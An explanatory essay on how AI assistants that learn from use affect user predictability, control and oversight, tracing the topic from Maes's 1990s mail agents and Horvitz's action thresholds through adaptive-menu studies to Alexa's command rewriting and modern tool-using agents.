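# User control and oversight in AI assistants that learn from interaction

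## How an assistant turns a command into actions, and where learning enters

An AI assistant is software that turns a user's request in ordinary language into one or more actions. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, which plays music and controls lights by spoken command, ChatGPT when it searches a mailbox, and coding agents that edit a programmer's files. Many assistants change with use by storing facts about the user or learning new meanings for a phrase, and some run on a model that its maker retrains on customers' reactions. Users also often give an assistant more freedom as they come to trust it.

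An assistant that learns from use spares people from explaining every week which Anna they mean. But it may also behave differently in June than it did in March without anyone having told the user. Whether learning weakens the user's ability to predict and control the assistant, as is commonly claimed, depends a good deal on where in the system the learning happens.

### One request, two designs

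Take the request "move my dentist appointment to next week and tell Anna".

The older design is a pipeline. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that Amazon offered to outside developers, who had by then built more than 25,000 add-on "skills" for Alexa. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A classifier then matches the text to an intent, which is one of the actions the developer defined in advance, and a step called slot filling picks out the details. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to a function call, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. Alexa sends that call to the developer's web service, which runs a fixed program. In the dentist example, the call might be "MoveAppointment", with "dentist" and "next week" in the slots.

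The system has dropped the message to Anna. The classifier can choose only from a finite set of intents, as *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022) explains, and some systems, including the French smart-home system in *End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022), allow only one per sentence. Alexa's customers also could not use its built-in functions while a skill was open. The user would therefore have had to move the appointment, leave the skill and then dictate a message to Anna. This is clumsy, but each step is predictable.

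Newer assistants run a large language model, a program trained to continue text, in a loop. Engineers call the result an agent. In the loop that *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) describes, the model receives the request together with a list of tools, such as a calendar search or a message sender. It outputs a call to one of them, and other software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no further tool call. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) adds that the loop also ends when it reaches a maximum number of steps. A survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), traces this loop to a method called ReAct and treats it as standard.

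In the dentist example, an agent might find the appointment on Thursday at ten, query the clinic's booking page, get back three free times and choose Tuesday at nine because the calendar is empty then. It might next look up Anna, find two of them, pick the one the user wrote to most recently and send her the new time. The user specified almost none of this. The pipeline does the command mapping (turning what the user said into a specific action with specific details) once, against a fixed list, while the agent does it on every turn of the loop, and its later choices depend on results that nobody had at the start. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, counts this as an advantage, because a model that does all its reasoning before it acts cannot adapt to what it finds. But it also means that the user has no complete plan to read and approve at the start.

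Stopping an agent can also be harder. In the *MCP-AgentBench* tests, some models issued one tool call per step, while others, including GPT-4o, could issue several at once. If an agent makes the booking and messages Anna in the same step, the user can't intervene between the two.

Even without learning, the agent is harder to predict than the pipeline. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model picks the next word with some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. Anyone who attributes an assistant's unexpected behavior to learning therefore has to account for the unexpected behavior that would have occurred without it.

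### Feedback, reward and weights

Assistants learn from interaction data, the record of what users asked, what the assistant did and how the users reacted. Some reactions are explicit feedback, which the user means as a judgement, such as a thumbs-down or "no, the other Anna". Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from behaviour, such as when the user rephrases the request, stops the assistant halfway or edits the draft before sending it.

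Developers like implicit feedback because users give it without extra effort. Asking for ratings interrupts people, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, instead searched two large collections of logged conversations for users' reactions. Training on these reactions gave mixed results. Using what the user objected to, and not just the fact that they objected, helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Such data might mislead because a person who rephrases a request may be correcting the assistant or may have changed their mind.

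Users who give explicit feedback can share more than they intend. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general.

Training changes a model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines what the model outputs. OpenAI's help page gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. Each round of training shifts the weights slightly until "right" or "around" becomes likely. Users can't read or edit the weights. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint.

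Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights according to a score, called the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the trainers' system rates each one, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals in the reward, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training raises the reward whatever it measures, so how much each signal counts shapes the model's behaviour.

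### What a conversation leaves unchanged

Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, suspected that one of the most common misconceptions about chatbots is that the model learns from users as they type. He had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 users in China and found some who thought ChatGPT's memory was a form of further training on their chats. Others made the opposite mistake and thought that nothing was kept beyond the chat window. The sample was small and mostly young and well educated, so the study doesn't show how common either belief is.

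In today's products, the model's weights don't change during a conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the available text, including earlier turns, and the model computes a reply from that text and its weights. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, explain why the model can still seem to learn. Models contain circuits that detect a pattern earlier in the text and continue it, so a preference stated at the top of a chat can shape a reply much further down without changing the circuits. Willison quotes an engineer at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, who describes tens of thousands of servers loading the same file, which never changes once loaded. An article in The Conversation (2025) points out that a user who corrects a chatbot's mistake has not corrected it for anybody else.

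Makers have reasons to keep a released model's weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a model collects test reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs between release and retirement, each referring to one exact checkpoint. If the weights change, those documents no longer describe the model in use. The paper also proposes a way for a released model to keep learning despite this, though one of the eight steps in its argument remains open. Keeping weights fixed is therefore a practice that makers could abandon.

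The popular belief is partly true. Today's chat does not alter the model that is answering, but it may help shape a later checkpoint, which other people will also use. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user opts out. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reported that six leading US companies feed user inputs back into their models, and that not all of them let users refuse.

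### Four places where use changes behaviour

Use can change an assistant's behaviour through the command mapping, the memory, the weights or the permissions that the user grants.

| Where the change sits | How fast it can come | Whom it affects | Whether the user can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command mapping | Minutes of retraining in Alexa's 2017 kit | Everyone who uses the command | Rarely |
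| Memory | By the next conversation | Usually one user | Yes, where the product displays it |
| Weights | Hours to months | Everyone on that checkpoint | No |
| Permissions | At once | Usually one user | Yes, where the product lists them |

The table's cells are approximate. A skill maps commands to actions partly through the developer's list of intents and sample phrases, which at least the developer can read. But Alexa's speech recogniser also learned from customers. Kumar and colleagues added its own transcripts of customers' speech to its training data, giving less weight to doubtful ones so that mishearings would not reinforce themselves. A customer had no practical way to trace a changed result to the other customers whose speech had caused it. Alexa later also rewrote commands based on other users' corrections. An agent has no separate mapping to retrain. The action it takes on "tell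 Anna" depends on the model's weights and the text the model is given, so learning affects that action by changing one of those.

Memory is text or data about the user that the system stores outside the model and supplies to it in later conversations. If the agent has a note that Anna is the user's sister, it sends the next message to the right person, and the user can delete the note. Fabes and colleagues call this kind of change "configurative", in contrast to a "constitutive" change in the weights, though it can do much more than adjust settings. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and gave it a store of written rules, each drawn from a finished task. They tested it on 97 simulated banking requests, with four attempts at each. When the model was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same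 model without the store. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. The gains on new requests may well be smaller, because the later attempts repeated the same tasks, and the researchers were testing a memory product they had built themselves. Even so, the result is strong evidence that an assistant's behaviour can change substantially while its weights stay fixed.

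Their store also does not fit neatly into the table's other two cells for memory. Every connected agent can draw on it, across users, and automatic routines merge old rules into new ones with no person checking them. Even readable text can contain things that no one wrote or asked for. In a sample of 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 4.64 per cent followed a direct command from the user. The system made the rest from ordinary conversation, without being told to.

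The weights used to change slowly. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in roughly its first year. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has produced a new checkpoint from users' reactions every five hours. A maker can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI once did for ChatGPT's users in about 24 hours. Users have much less control. They can opt out of having their conversations used in future training, but they still get a model shaped by other people's conversations.

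With permissions, it is the user who learns. An agent may begin by asking for approval before it changes the calendar or sends a message. After ten sensible bookings, the user ticks "always allow". The model has not changed, but the assistant can now act without asking. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, warn that people may hand over decisions in this way without knowing it, though they don't measure how often this happens. A permission is still the easiest of these changes to reverse, because the user set it and can find it on a settings page, provided they remember granting it.

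### Predictability, user control and oversight

Discussions of assistants often run together three things that can come apart.

Predictability is how well a user can foresee what the assistant will do with a given request. Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, say an assistant should avoid surprising its user and should check in at key decision points when it has found an unexpected way to do the task. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, suggest testing whether the user recognises the action as something they would or could have done themselves.

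User control is the power to set, change, stop and reverse what the assistant does. Suppose the agent always messages Anna as soon as the clinic confirms, and offers no way to cancel. The user can predict the message but can't prevent it. Suppose instead that the agent has a stop button, but cancels the old appointment before it has found a new one. The user could have stopped it, but didn't expect the cancellation and so had no reason to press the button.

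Oversight means watching what the assistant does, closely enough and early enough to step in. A user who reads the activity log that evening learns what happened, but too late to have overseen it in this sense. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a broader definition, which counts supervision by a person with authority over the system's operations or effects, and expects more of the checking to happen after the fact as agents multiply. Checking afterward might be enough for the dentist appointment, which the user can move again, but not for the message, which Anna has already read. A user who clicks "approve" forty times a day without reading isn't overseeing the assistant either, despite being present at every step. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) excludes such rubber-stamping and defines an overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor consciously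 and to intervene. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control require still more, including a person who understands the system and can answer for its actions.

How far an intervention reaches depends on where the assistant stores what it has learned. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates real-time oversight, which halts or overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, which redesigns or retrains the system. A user who stops a message from going to the wrong Anna is exercising real-time oversight. If the error came from a note in memory, the user can also remove the cause by deleting the note. Only the maker can remove a cause that lies in the model's weights, though the user can still catch individual messages.

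## Learning mail agents and adaptive menus, 1994 to 2008

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and her students at the MIT Media Laboratory built email and calendar assistants that stored what they learned as a list of the user's past actions. Two settings let the user control when the program could act alone. Their work started a debate about whether an assistant can learn and still leave its user in charge. The people who took up that question produced a formula for deciding when an assistant should act, several experiments and much design advice.

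Maes presented the idea to a wide audience in a 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the article, identifies the two problems she wanted to solve as competence (how an agent gets the knowledge it needs to help) and trust (how a user comes to feel comfortable handing over a task).

Existing approaches did badly on both. Users could write their own rules for sorting mail, but they had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. Alternatively, an engineer could build in expert knowledge, but this took a huge amount of work, the knowledge stayed fixed, and users might not know the program's limits. Maes proposed that the agent should start with very little knowledge and learn the rest by watching the user. This works only if the user's work is repetitive, and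 it is worthwhile only if different users repeat different things.

### How a mail agent decided whether to act

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes how the mail agent recorded what the user did. Each time the user acted on a message, the agent stored the situation and the action as a pair. Programmers chose the features that described the situation, such as the sender, the people copied in, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user had already replied.

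When a new message arrived, the agent calculated its distance from every remembered one. The distance was a weighted sum over the features, and the agent gave a large weight to any feature that had tended to occur with a particular action. If the user nearly always filed mail from a certain sender in the same folder, for example, the sender's name got a large weight. The agent then took the closest few examples, say five, and picked the action they best supported.

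It also computed a confidence in that choice:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ / n₁) / (d₂ / n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) / N

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest example with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of close examples with that action. The corresponding distance and count for examples with any other action are d₂ and n₂, and N is the number of examples consulted. A negative result counts as zero.

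Suppose the user filed four of the five closest messages and deleted one, with the nearest filed message at distance 0.2 and the deleted one at 0.8. The confidence is 1 − 0.05/0.8, or about 0.94. If the user filed three and deleted two, with the nearest filed message at 0.4 and the nearest deleted one at 0.6, the confidence falls to about 0.56. The last part of the formula keeps the confidence low while the agent has few similar examples.

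The agent then applied two thresholds, which the user set separately for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it offered a suggestion that the user could take or ignore. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the agent would file the message in the first case and only suggest filing it in the second. A cautious user could let the agent file mail at 0.9 but require 0.99 before it deleted anything.

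The agent kept a record of the actions it took on its own, which the user could review on request, and the user could tell it not to repeat an action. Users could also teach the agent deliberately. For example, to have all mail from one person filed in the same folder, they made a dummy message with only the sender filled in and dragged it to that folder. Because the agent stored individual examples instead of reducing them to rules, it could explain a suggestion by pointing to earlier messages that the user had handled the same way.

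This gave users a lot of control, but the agent's behavior was harder to predict. The agent added new examples at once but recalculated the feature weights offline, for instance at night or over lunch. It also deleted its oldest examples when the memory filled up. So the kind of message that produced only a suggestion on Monday might go straight into a folder on Tuesday, even though the user had not changed either threshold. The confidence figure was also not a probability, so a do-it threshold of 0.9 did not mean that nine in ten of the agent's independent actions would be right. Maes and Kozierok suggested showing users a plot of the agent's past right and wrong predictions to help them choose sensible thresholds. Such a plot would help, at least until the user's habits changed.

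The 1993 results came from simulated users. Seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting invitations and scheduling problems, and all seven came to make mostly correct predictions. Their confidence was usually high when a prediction was correct and nearly always low when it was wrong, which is decent evidence that the confidence measure separated good guesses from bad ones. The results provide little evidence about whether a person with a real inbox would have felt in control, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the agents' learning.

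By 1994 the agents could also learn from each other. According to MIT News in 1995, an agent could query other agents through a bulletin board about what they would do in a given situation, and over time it learned which of them were good sources on which topics. This helped with the slow start. Maes told *Wired* that year, in an interview that Elon University excerpts, that agents had been learning the same things independently, such as that mailing lists matter less than personal mail. She also said that users would accept agents more easily if the agents earned their trust gradually. Borrowing experience conflicts slightly with earning trust, because it makes an agent useful sooner but means that its suggestions no longer rest only on things its own user did and might remember.

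### Shneiderman's objection and Maes's reply

Ben Shneiderman, who headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, thought designers should put their effort into something other than interface agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records his debate with Maes before two conference audiences.

Shneiderman's alternative was direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can reverse each small step. He showed FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as dots on a chart. Dragging the length slider removed the long films within a tenth of a second. A slider like this works the same way every time, and the user can see its effect.

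He had two main complaints about agents. The first was that people need to foresee what their actions will produce, and stop using automation when they can't. He cited cockpits and nuclear reactor control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to turn it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped. The second was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to hold the computer responsible for failures caused by programmers or operators.

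Shneiderman drew an illustration from an incident at one of the debates. Alan Wexelblat took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all of them came out blurred because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining this, Wexelblat, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no feedback. The incident is a fair example of automation that surprises its user, but the camera followed a fixed rule, and one sentence of instruction would have prevented the problem. With a learning agent, that instruction might be out of date by the next month, which makes Shneiderman's worry more serious than his example suggests.

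Maes argued that direct manipulation suits trained users and orderly data, whereas the Web was vast, disorderly, constantly changing and open to untrained users. She concluded that people have to delegate at some point, though she did not defend full autonomy. She also would not want to do some jobs even with a perfect interface. She would never repair her own car, for example, and was content to give up control over the details as long as the mechanic did the work reasonably well.

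The mechanic comparison works better for the details of a job than for its outcome. A car owner can often tell on the drive home whether the car is fixed, but a mail agent that misfiles a message may leave no sign that anything is missing. Maes thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right, and her partial answer was to choose applications where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting web pages. This is sensible, but it leaves out tasks where mistakes do serious harm. Her thresholds can make wrong deletions rarer, but they don't help the user see which message the agent will delete.

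She said that people should be responsible for software they delegate a task to, and she didn't see why agents were a special case. But a learning agent learns from behaviour that the user may never have meant as instruction. Someone who carelessly files a few messages during a busy week has, in a sense, trained the agent, but hasn't really made a choice in the way that someone who writes a bad rule has.

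By the end, Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the debate's title suggests. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptation below the surface if users could still predict what the system would do, as when a computer rearranges its disk without changing how anyone opens a file. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand an agent, bypass it and take control when they want to, and said the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. They still disagreed about whether an assistant's visible behaviour should change as it learns, and neither produced an experiment on that question. When an audience member asked for actual examples of bad agents, Shneiderman answered that he had already praised Firefly, the recommendation service Maes had founded, and that words like "agents" and "intelligent" mislead designers. He closed by pleading for studies of real users doing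 real tasks.

Maes has since become more critical of how engineers build agents. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers describes calling her decades after the debate and finding her still optimistic about personal automation but dismissive of "extremely naive" engineers who neglect how people deal with it. Her concerns included users trusting an AI tool's answers when they shouldn't.

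### Horvitz's rule for when to act

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz cited the debate but did not take a side. He worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, offered to help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. Horvitz worked out where the thresholds for acting should lie, whereas Maes had let users pick theirs by feel.

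The probability that the user has the goal is p. The assistant can act or not act, and the user can have the goal or not, which gives four outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is from the user's point of view. The figures here are illustrative.

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant does not act | 0.4 | 1 |

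Missing a chance to help scores 0.4 because the user can still open the calendar by hand.

The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For acting, this is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. For not acting, it is 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal when p = 1 − 0.6p, so p = 1/1.6 = 0.625. The assistant should act only when the probability is above this value.

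The general formula is easier to read with two abbreviations. Let C be the harm of an unwanted action, which is the utility of rightly doing nothing minus the utility of wrongly acting. Let B be the benefit of a wanted action, which is the utility of rightly acting minus the utility of wrongly doing nothing. Then:

threshold = C / (C + B)

In the example, C is 1 and B is 0.6. If the unwanted action is much worse, such as sending an invitation to a client instead of opening a calendar window, its utility might be −3. C then becomes 4, and the threshold rises to 4/4.6, or about 0.87. (Horvitz's scale runs from zero to one. Adding 3 to all four utilities and dividing by 4 returns them to that scale without changing the threshold.) This calculation gives a reason and a number for Maes's advice about actions that are hard to reverse.

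The assistant can also ask the user. Asking interrupts even a user who wants help, but asking needlessly is usually less bad than acting needlessly. Suppose that asking is worth 0.8 if the user has the goal and 0.7 if not. In the first version of the example, the assistant should then ask whenever p is between about 0.43 and 0.78. In the version with the client, it should go on asking up to about 0.95. If questions annoy the user enough, the range shrinks and can vanish, leaving the assistant to choose between acting unasked and keeping quiet. The approval prompts of today's coding agents are a similar option between those two.

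A university lecture by Mutlu still presents Horvitz's paper as the foundational framework for software that takes the initiative. However, the paper's rule is reliable only if the numbers put into it are accurate.

One of those is p, which has to be calibrated. The user should want help with about nine in ten of the messages that get a p of 0.9. If the true figure is 0.6, acting in the client example has an expected utility of −0.6, while doing nothing has one of 0.64. LookOut's training shows how such an error could arise. Its classifier first learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. If only one message in ten were relevant in a real inbox, a classifier calibrated on the balanced set would give a p of 0.9 to messages whose true probability is 0.5, unless someone corrected for the difference. Horvitz reports no test of how well calibrated LookOut's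 probabilities were in ordinary use. The program kept learning from its user, which might have made its probabilities more accurate. But it counted a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it, and people open calendars for other reasons too.

The utilities also have to reflect the user's own preferences. LookOut came with default values, and users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Few people could say offhand whether an unwanted appointment should be rated 0 or −3, so most presumably kept the defaults, which were someone else's guess about how bad mistakes are.

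Horvitz also let the utilities vary with circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an interruption is more disruptive then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help matters more. This makes the assistant's behaviour better suited to the user's situation but harder to predict, since the same email might bring up the calendar on one afternoon and nothing on the next. The rule maximises expected usefulness and doesn't account for predictability unless the designer includes a penalty for surprising the user.

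Some of Horvitz's other principles give more support to Shneiderman's position. Users should be able to start or dismiss the service easily, and an assistant that is unsure should do less and do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the likely week. A wrong guess of that kind does very little harm, which is also a reason to let the assistant make it at a lower level of confidence.

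### Menus that rearrange themselves

Some of the controlled studies that Shneiderman had asked for tested menus that move their items according to use. Such a menu is a small learning assistant, and researchers can time people using it very precisely.

Microsoft put adaptive menus into Office 2000. A menu opened in a short version, and the user had to wait a few seconds or click an arrow to see the rest. Anything the user chose from the long version appeared in the short one next time, and unused items eventually dropped out of the short one. Users could switch the feature off or reset it, but they could not see or edit what the program had recorded about them.

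Findlater and McGrenere's *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004) tested this kind of adaptation against two alternatives. Each menu had a top section with room for four items. In the static version, those items never changed. In the adaptable version, the section began empty and users filled it by clicking arrows. In the adaptive version, the software filled it with two frequently used items and two recently used ones.

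The designers wanted the adaptive menu to be as predictable as possible. Its top section held two recently used items and two frequently used ones. If the user picked an item already in that section, nothing moved. If the user picked an item lower down, it moved up and replaced one of the four. The software compared the less recently used of the two recent items with the less often used of the two frequent items. If the recent item had been used fewer times, it was removed. Otherwise the frequent item was removed and the recent one took its place. Users could easily predict that the last item they chose would be in the top section, but to work out which item it had displaced, they had to keep count of their past choices.

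The 27 participants, all undergraduates, used all three menus in varying order. For each menu they made the same sequence of 200 selections twice, the first time as a warm-up. Findlater and McGrenere took the sequences from 20 weeks of an office administrator's use of Microsoft Word. They replaced the command names with names of cities, drinks and other things so that nobody could rely on knowing Word. The fastest third earned $10 on top of their $10 fee.

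People were significantly faster with the static menu than with the adaptive one. Under certain conditions, they were also faster with the adaptable menu than with the adaptive one, and in those conditions their speeds with the adaptable and static menus were not significantly different. Most participants liked the adaptable menu best.

This supports Shneiderman, but the static menu had an advantage that no real product could match, because the experimenters knew the whole task sequence in advance and gave the menu the four items that came up most. The adaptive menu started with the same four and could move away from them. A designer who has to guess what millions of people will need would do worse. Findlater and McGrenere also cite an older experiment by Greenberg and Witten that found the opposite. People found names faster in a telephone directory that gave shorter paths to the entries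 they used most. The 2004 result is therefore evidence only against this adaptive menu in a short session, rather than against adaptation in general.

The adaptable menu also had an advantage, because participants had a break between the two runs in which to arrange it and little else to do. Outside the laboratory people customise very little because they lack time and interest and find it difficult, as Mackay had found among users of the Unix operating system. *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004), Findlater's thesis, followed this up with a second study and found a hint that people who have used a self-adjusting menu become more willing to adjust one themselves, but the study had little statistical power and the effect was not significant. If the effect is real, a program that changes a few things itself might get more people to take control than one that leaves everything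 to them.

The 2004 comparison didn't show whether the adaptive menu did worse because its predictions were inaccurate or because users couldn't foresee them. Gajos, Everitt, Tan and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, varied accuracy and predictability separately. Their software copied commands the user was predicted to need into an extra toolbar and left the originals where they were. They set accuracy, meaning how often the toolbar contained the needed command, at either 50 or 70 per cent. They filled the toolbar either predictably, using a simple rule about recent use, or more or less at random.

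Users were more satisfied when the toolbar was more accurate and when it was more predictable. To the researchers' surprise, accuracy had the stronger effect on speed, how much people used the toolbar and some of the satisfaction ratings. People will apparently accept an assistant they can't fully predict if it is right often enough.

That result may not hold far beyond toolbars. When the toolbar was wrong, the user lost only a moment because the command was still in its usual place, whereas by the time a user notices a mail agent's mistake, the message may already have gone. In Horvitz's terms, the experiment kept C close to zero, where an unforeseen action does the least harm. The comparison also depends on the sizes of the two changes, and there is no common unit for measuring a rise from 50 to 70 per cent accuracy against a change from random to rule-based.

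### Trust in CALO, a learning office assistant

Adaptive menus are easy to measure, but users don't delegate tasks to them. CALO, a large research project led by the institute SRI International with funding from the US Defense Department, came closer to what Maes had in mind. Its goal was to build an assistant that would help with email, meetings and tasks and improve with use. For *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) interviewed people who had been testing the assistant.

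Glass and colleagues sorted the testers' feedback into eight themes. Some testers felt ignored because they told the system something and it did something else. Testers also wanted to know why CALO had acted as it did, where its information came from and how accurate they could expect it to be. They wanted ways to check its work before giving it more independence. The researchers concluded that an assistant able to explain itself could address most of these concerns.

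The menu experiments could hardly have picked up the complaint about being ignored. A user who corrects a learning assistant expects the correction to have an effect. If nothing visibly changes, the user can't tell whether the system missed the correction, is waiting for more examples or has learned something different from it. Maes's agents could at least show the examples behind a suggestion. CALO combined many learning components, which made a short and honest explanation harder to give. The study consisted of interviews about an unfinished prototype and did not compare testers who had explanations with testers who had none, so it is better evidence of what bothered people than of what would have fixed it.

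### Microsoft's design rules of 2019

Two decades after LookOut, Horvitz and other Microsoft researchers gathered the field's advice into 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Vorvoreanu et al., 2019). They had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 widely used products. This tested whether practitioners could understand the guidelines and find cases of products following or breaking them, but did not measure whether following them gives users more control.

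Several of them deal with learning. An assistant should learn from what the user does, but "update and adapt cautiously" by limiting disruptive changes. It should offer global controls that let the user decide in one place what the system monitors and how it behaves. It should also notify users about changes and show them how their actions will affect its future behavior, which addresses the complaint of testers who felt that CALO ignored them.

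One of Horvitz's twelve principles from 1999 was that the system should keep learning by observation, but none required it to tell users when its behaviour had changed as a result. The later guidelines treat change itself as something to manage, which is closer to what Shneiderman had wanted. They don't specify how much change is too much, and the menu studies suggest that this depends on how accurate the system is and how serious its mistakes are.

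The guideline on notification also has a gap. Under it, a system should notify users when it adds or updates a capability. Read narrowly, this doesn't cover a mail agent that recalculates its weights overnight and then starts filing messages it used to ask about, because the agent has gained no new capability.

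## Alexa: commands rewritten from other users' corrections

Each MIT mail agent learned mostly from its own user. Amazon's engineers used requests from millions of Alexa customers to change how Alexa interpreted commands for everyone. When enough customers made one request, got a poor result and then made a different request that worked, Alexa started replacing the first request with the second before acting on it. Customers could benefit from other people's corrections, but Alexa didn't ask them whether the replacement was what they meant.

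Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, described the system after it had run for more than nine months. Amazon had typically improved Alexa by having people transcribe and label requests, which was slow and expensive. But customers were already correcting many errors themselves. When the speech recogniser turned a request for the band Imagine Dragons into "play maj and dragons", Alexa replied that it couldn't find that artist. Some customers gave up, but others repeated the request more clearly and got the band.

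### How a correction became a rewrite

The team first split three months of anonymised logs into sessions. A session is a series of requests from one customer to one device, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests.

They represented each request by the intent and slots that Alexa had found in it. For example, the interpretation of "play despicable me" was "Music, PlayMusicIntent, AlbumName: despicable me". They counted different wordings with the same interpretation together, so the software could find patterns across them.

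The software labeled every session a success or a failure. If the customer's last word was "stop" or "cancel", the software removed it and marked the request before it as a failure. A session also counted as a failure if it ended with Alexa unable to find what the customer wanted. With a few exceptions, every other session counted as a success. If a customer let the wrong song play because they were washing dishes, the session would therefore have counted as a success.

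Together, the sessions form an absorbing Markov chain, a map in which each interpretation is a point and arrows show how often customers moved from one point to the next. The chance of each move depends only on the current point, not on how the customer got there. Success and failure are "absorbing" because a session ends when it reaches either of them.

Let s be the interpretation of the original request and t a possible replacement. The score for rewriting s as t is:

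score = P(success | t) × N(s, t)

P(success | t) is the share of visits to t that lead directly to success. N(s, t) is the average number of times a customer who starts at s reaches t, by any route. The software picks the replacement with the highest score, as long as that score is higher than P(success | s), the original's chance of direct success.

Suppose Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" from 100 customers. Ten of them get what they want, 50 give up, and 40 go on to say "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. N is 0.4, so "play imagine dragons" scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The original scores 0.10, so Alexa starts replacing it with the new wording. Longer routes to the new wording also count. If ten of the 50 who gave up had instead tried a third wording, and five of those had then said "play imagine dragons", N would be 0.45 and the score would be about 0.41.

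Repeating the same words doesn't count as a failure. Ponnusamy and colleagues give the example of customers trying to play the album *Despicable Me*. From the first, faulty interpretation, a quarter of the moves repeat it, a quarter end in failure, and half lead through another wording to the right album, which always succeeds. A repeat puts the customer back at the start, so the other wording scores one half divided by three quarters, or two thirds. The faulty interpretation scores zero because it never succeeds directly.

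The share of customers satisfied by the rewrite may differ from its score of 0.36. If all 100 wanted Imagine Dragons, about 90 would be satisfied. The score is lower because only 40 people showed that they wanted this. Nobody knows what the 50 who gave up wanted, and the ten who were happy with the original result will get the rewrite too.

Finally, the software converts the winning interpretation back into words and stores it in a table with the original wording, for example pairing "play babe shark" with "play baby shark". A daily job updates the table. When the recogniser's output exactly matches the original wording in an entry, Alexa passes the replacement to the rest of the pipeline. In the 2019 design, every customer shared the same table.

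### What the improvement figures measure

Ponnusamy and colleagues published examples of rewrites that they considered good and bad:

| What the recogniser produced | What Alexa acted on | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| play shadow by lady gaga | play shallow by lady gaga | Good |
| turn the volume to half | volume five | Good |
| don't ever play that song again | thumbs down this song | Good |
| play swaggy playlist | shuffle my songs | Bad |
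| play carter five by lil wayne | play carter four by lil wayne | Bad |

In the Lady Gaga example, Alexa replaced the recogniser's mistake with what the customer had probably said, which is hard to see as a loss of control. The third rewrite is more debatable because the customer asked for a permanent ban and Alexa recorded a dislike, which might not keep the song from coming back.

The bad rewrites have different causes. When a request keeps failing, customers try many alternatives, and the one they have in common may be as vague as "shuffle my songs". In the Lil Wayne example, the original request may have failed during part of the three months, so that customers settled for a similar album, which the software treated as a correction.

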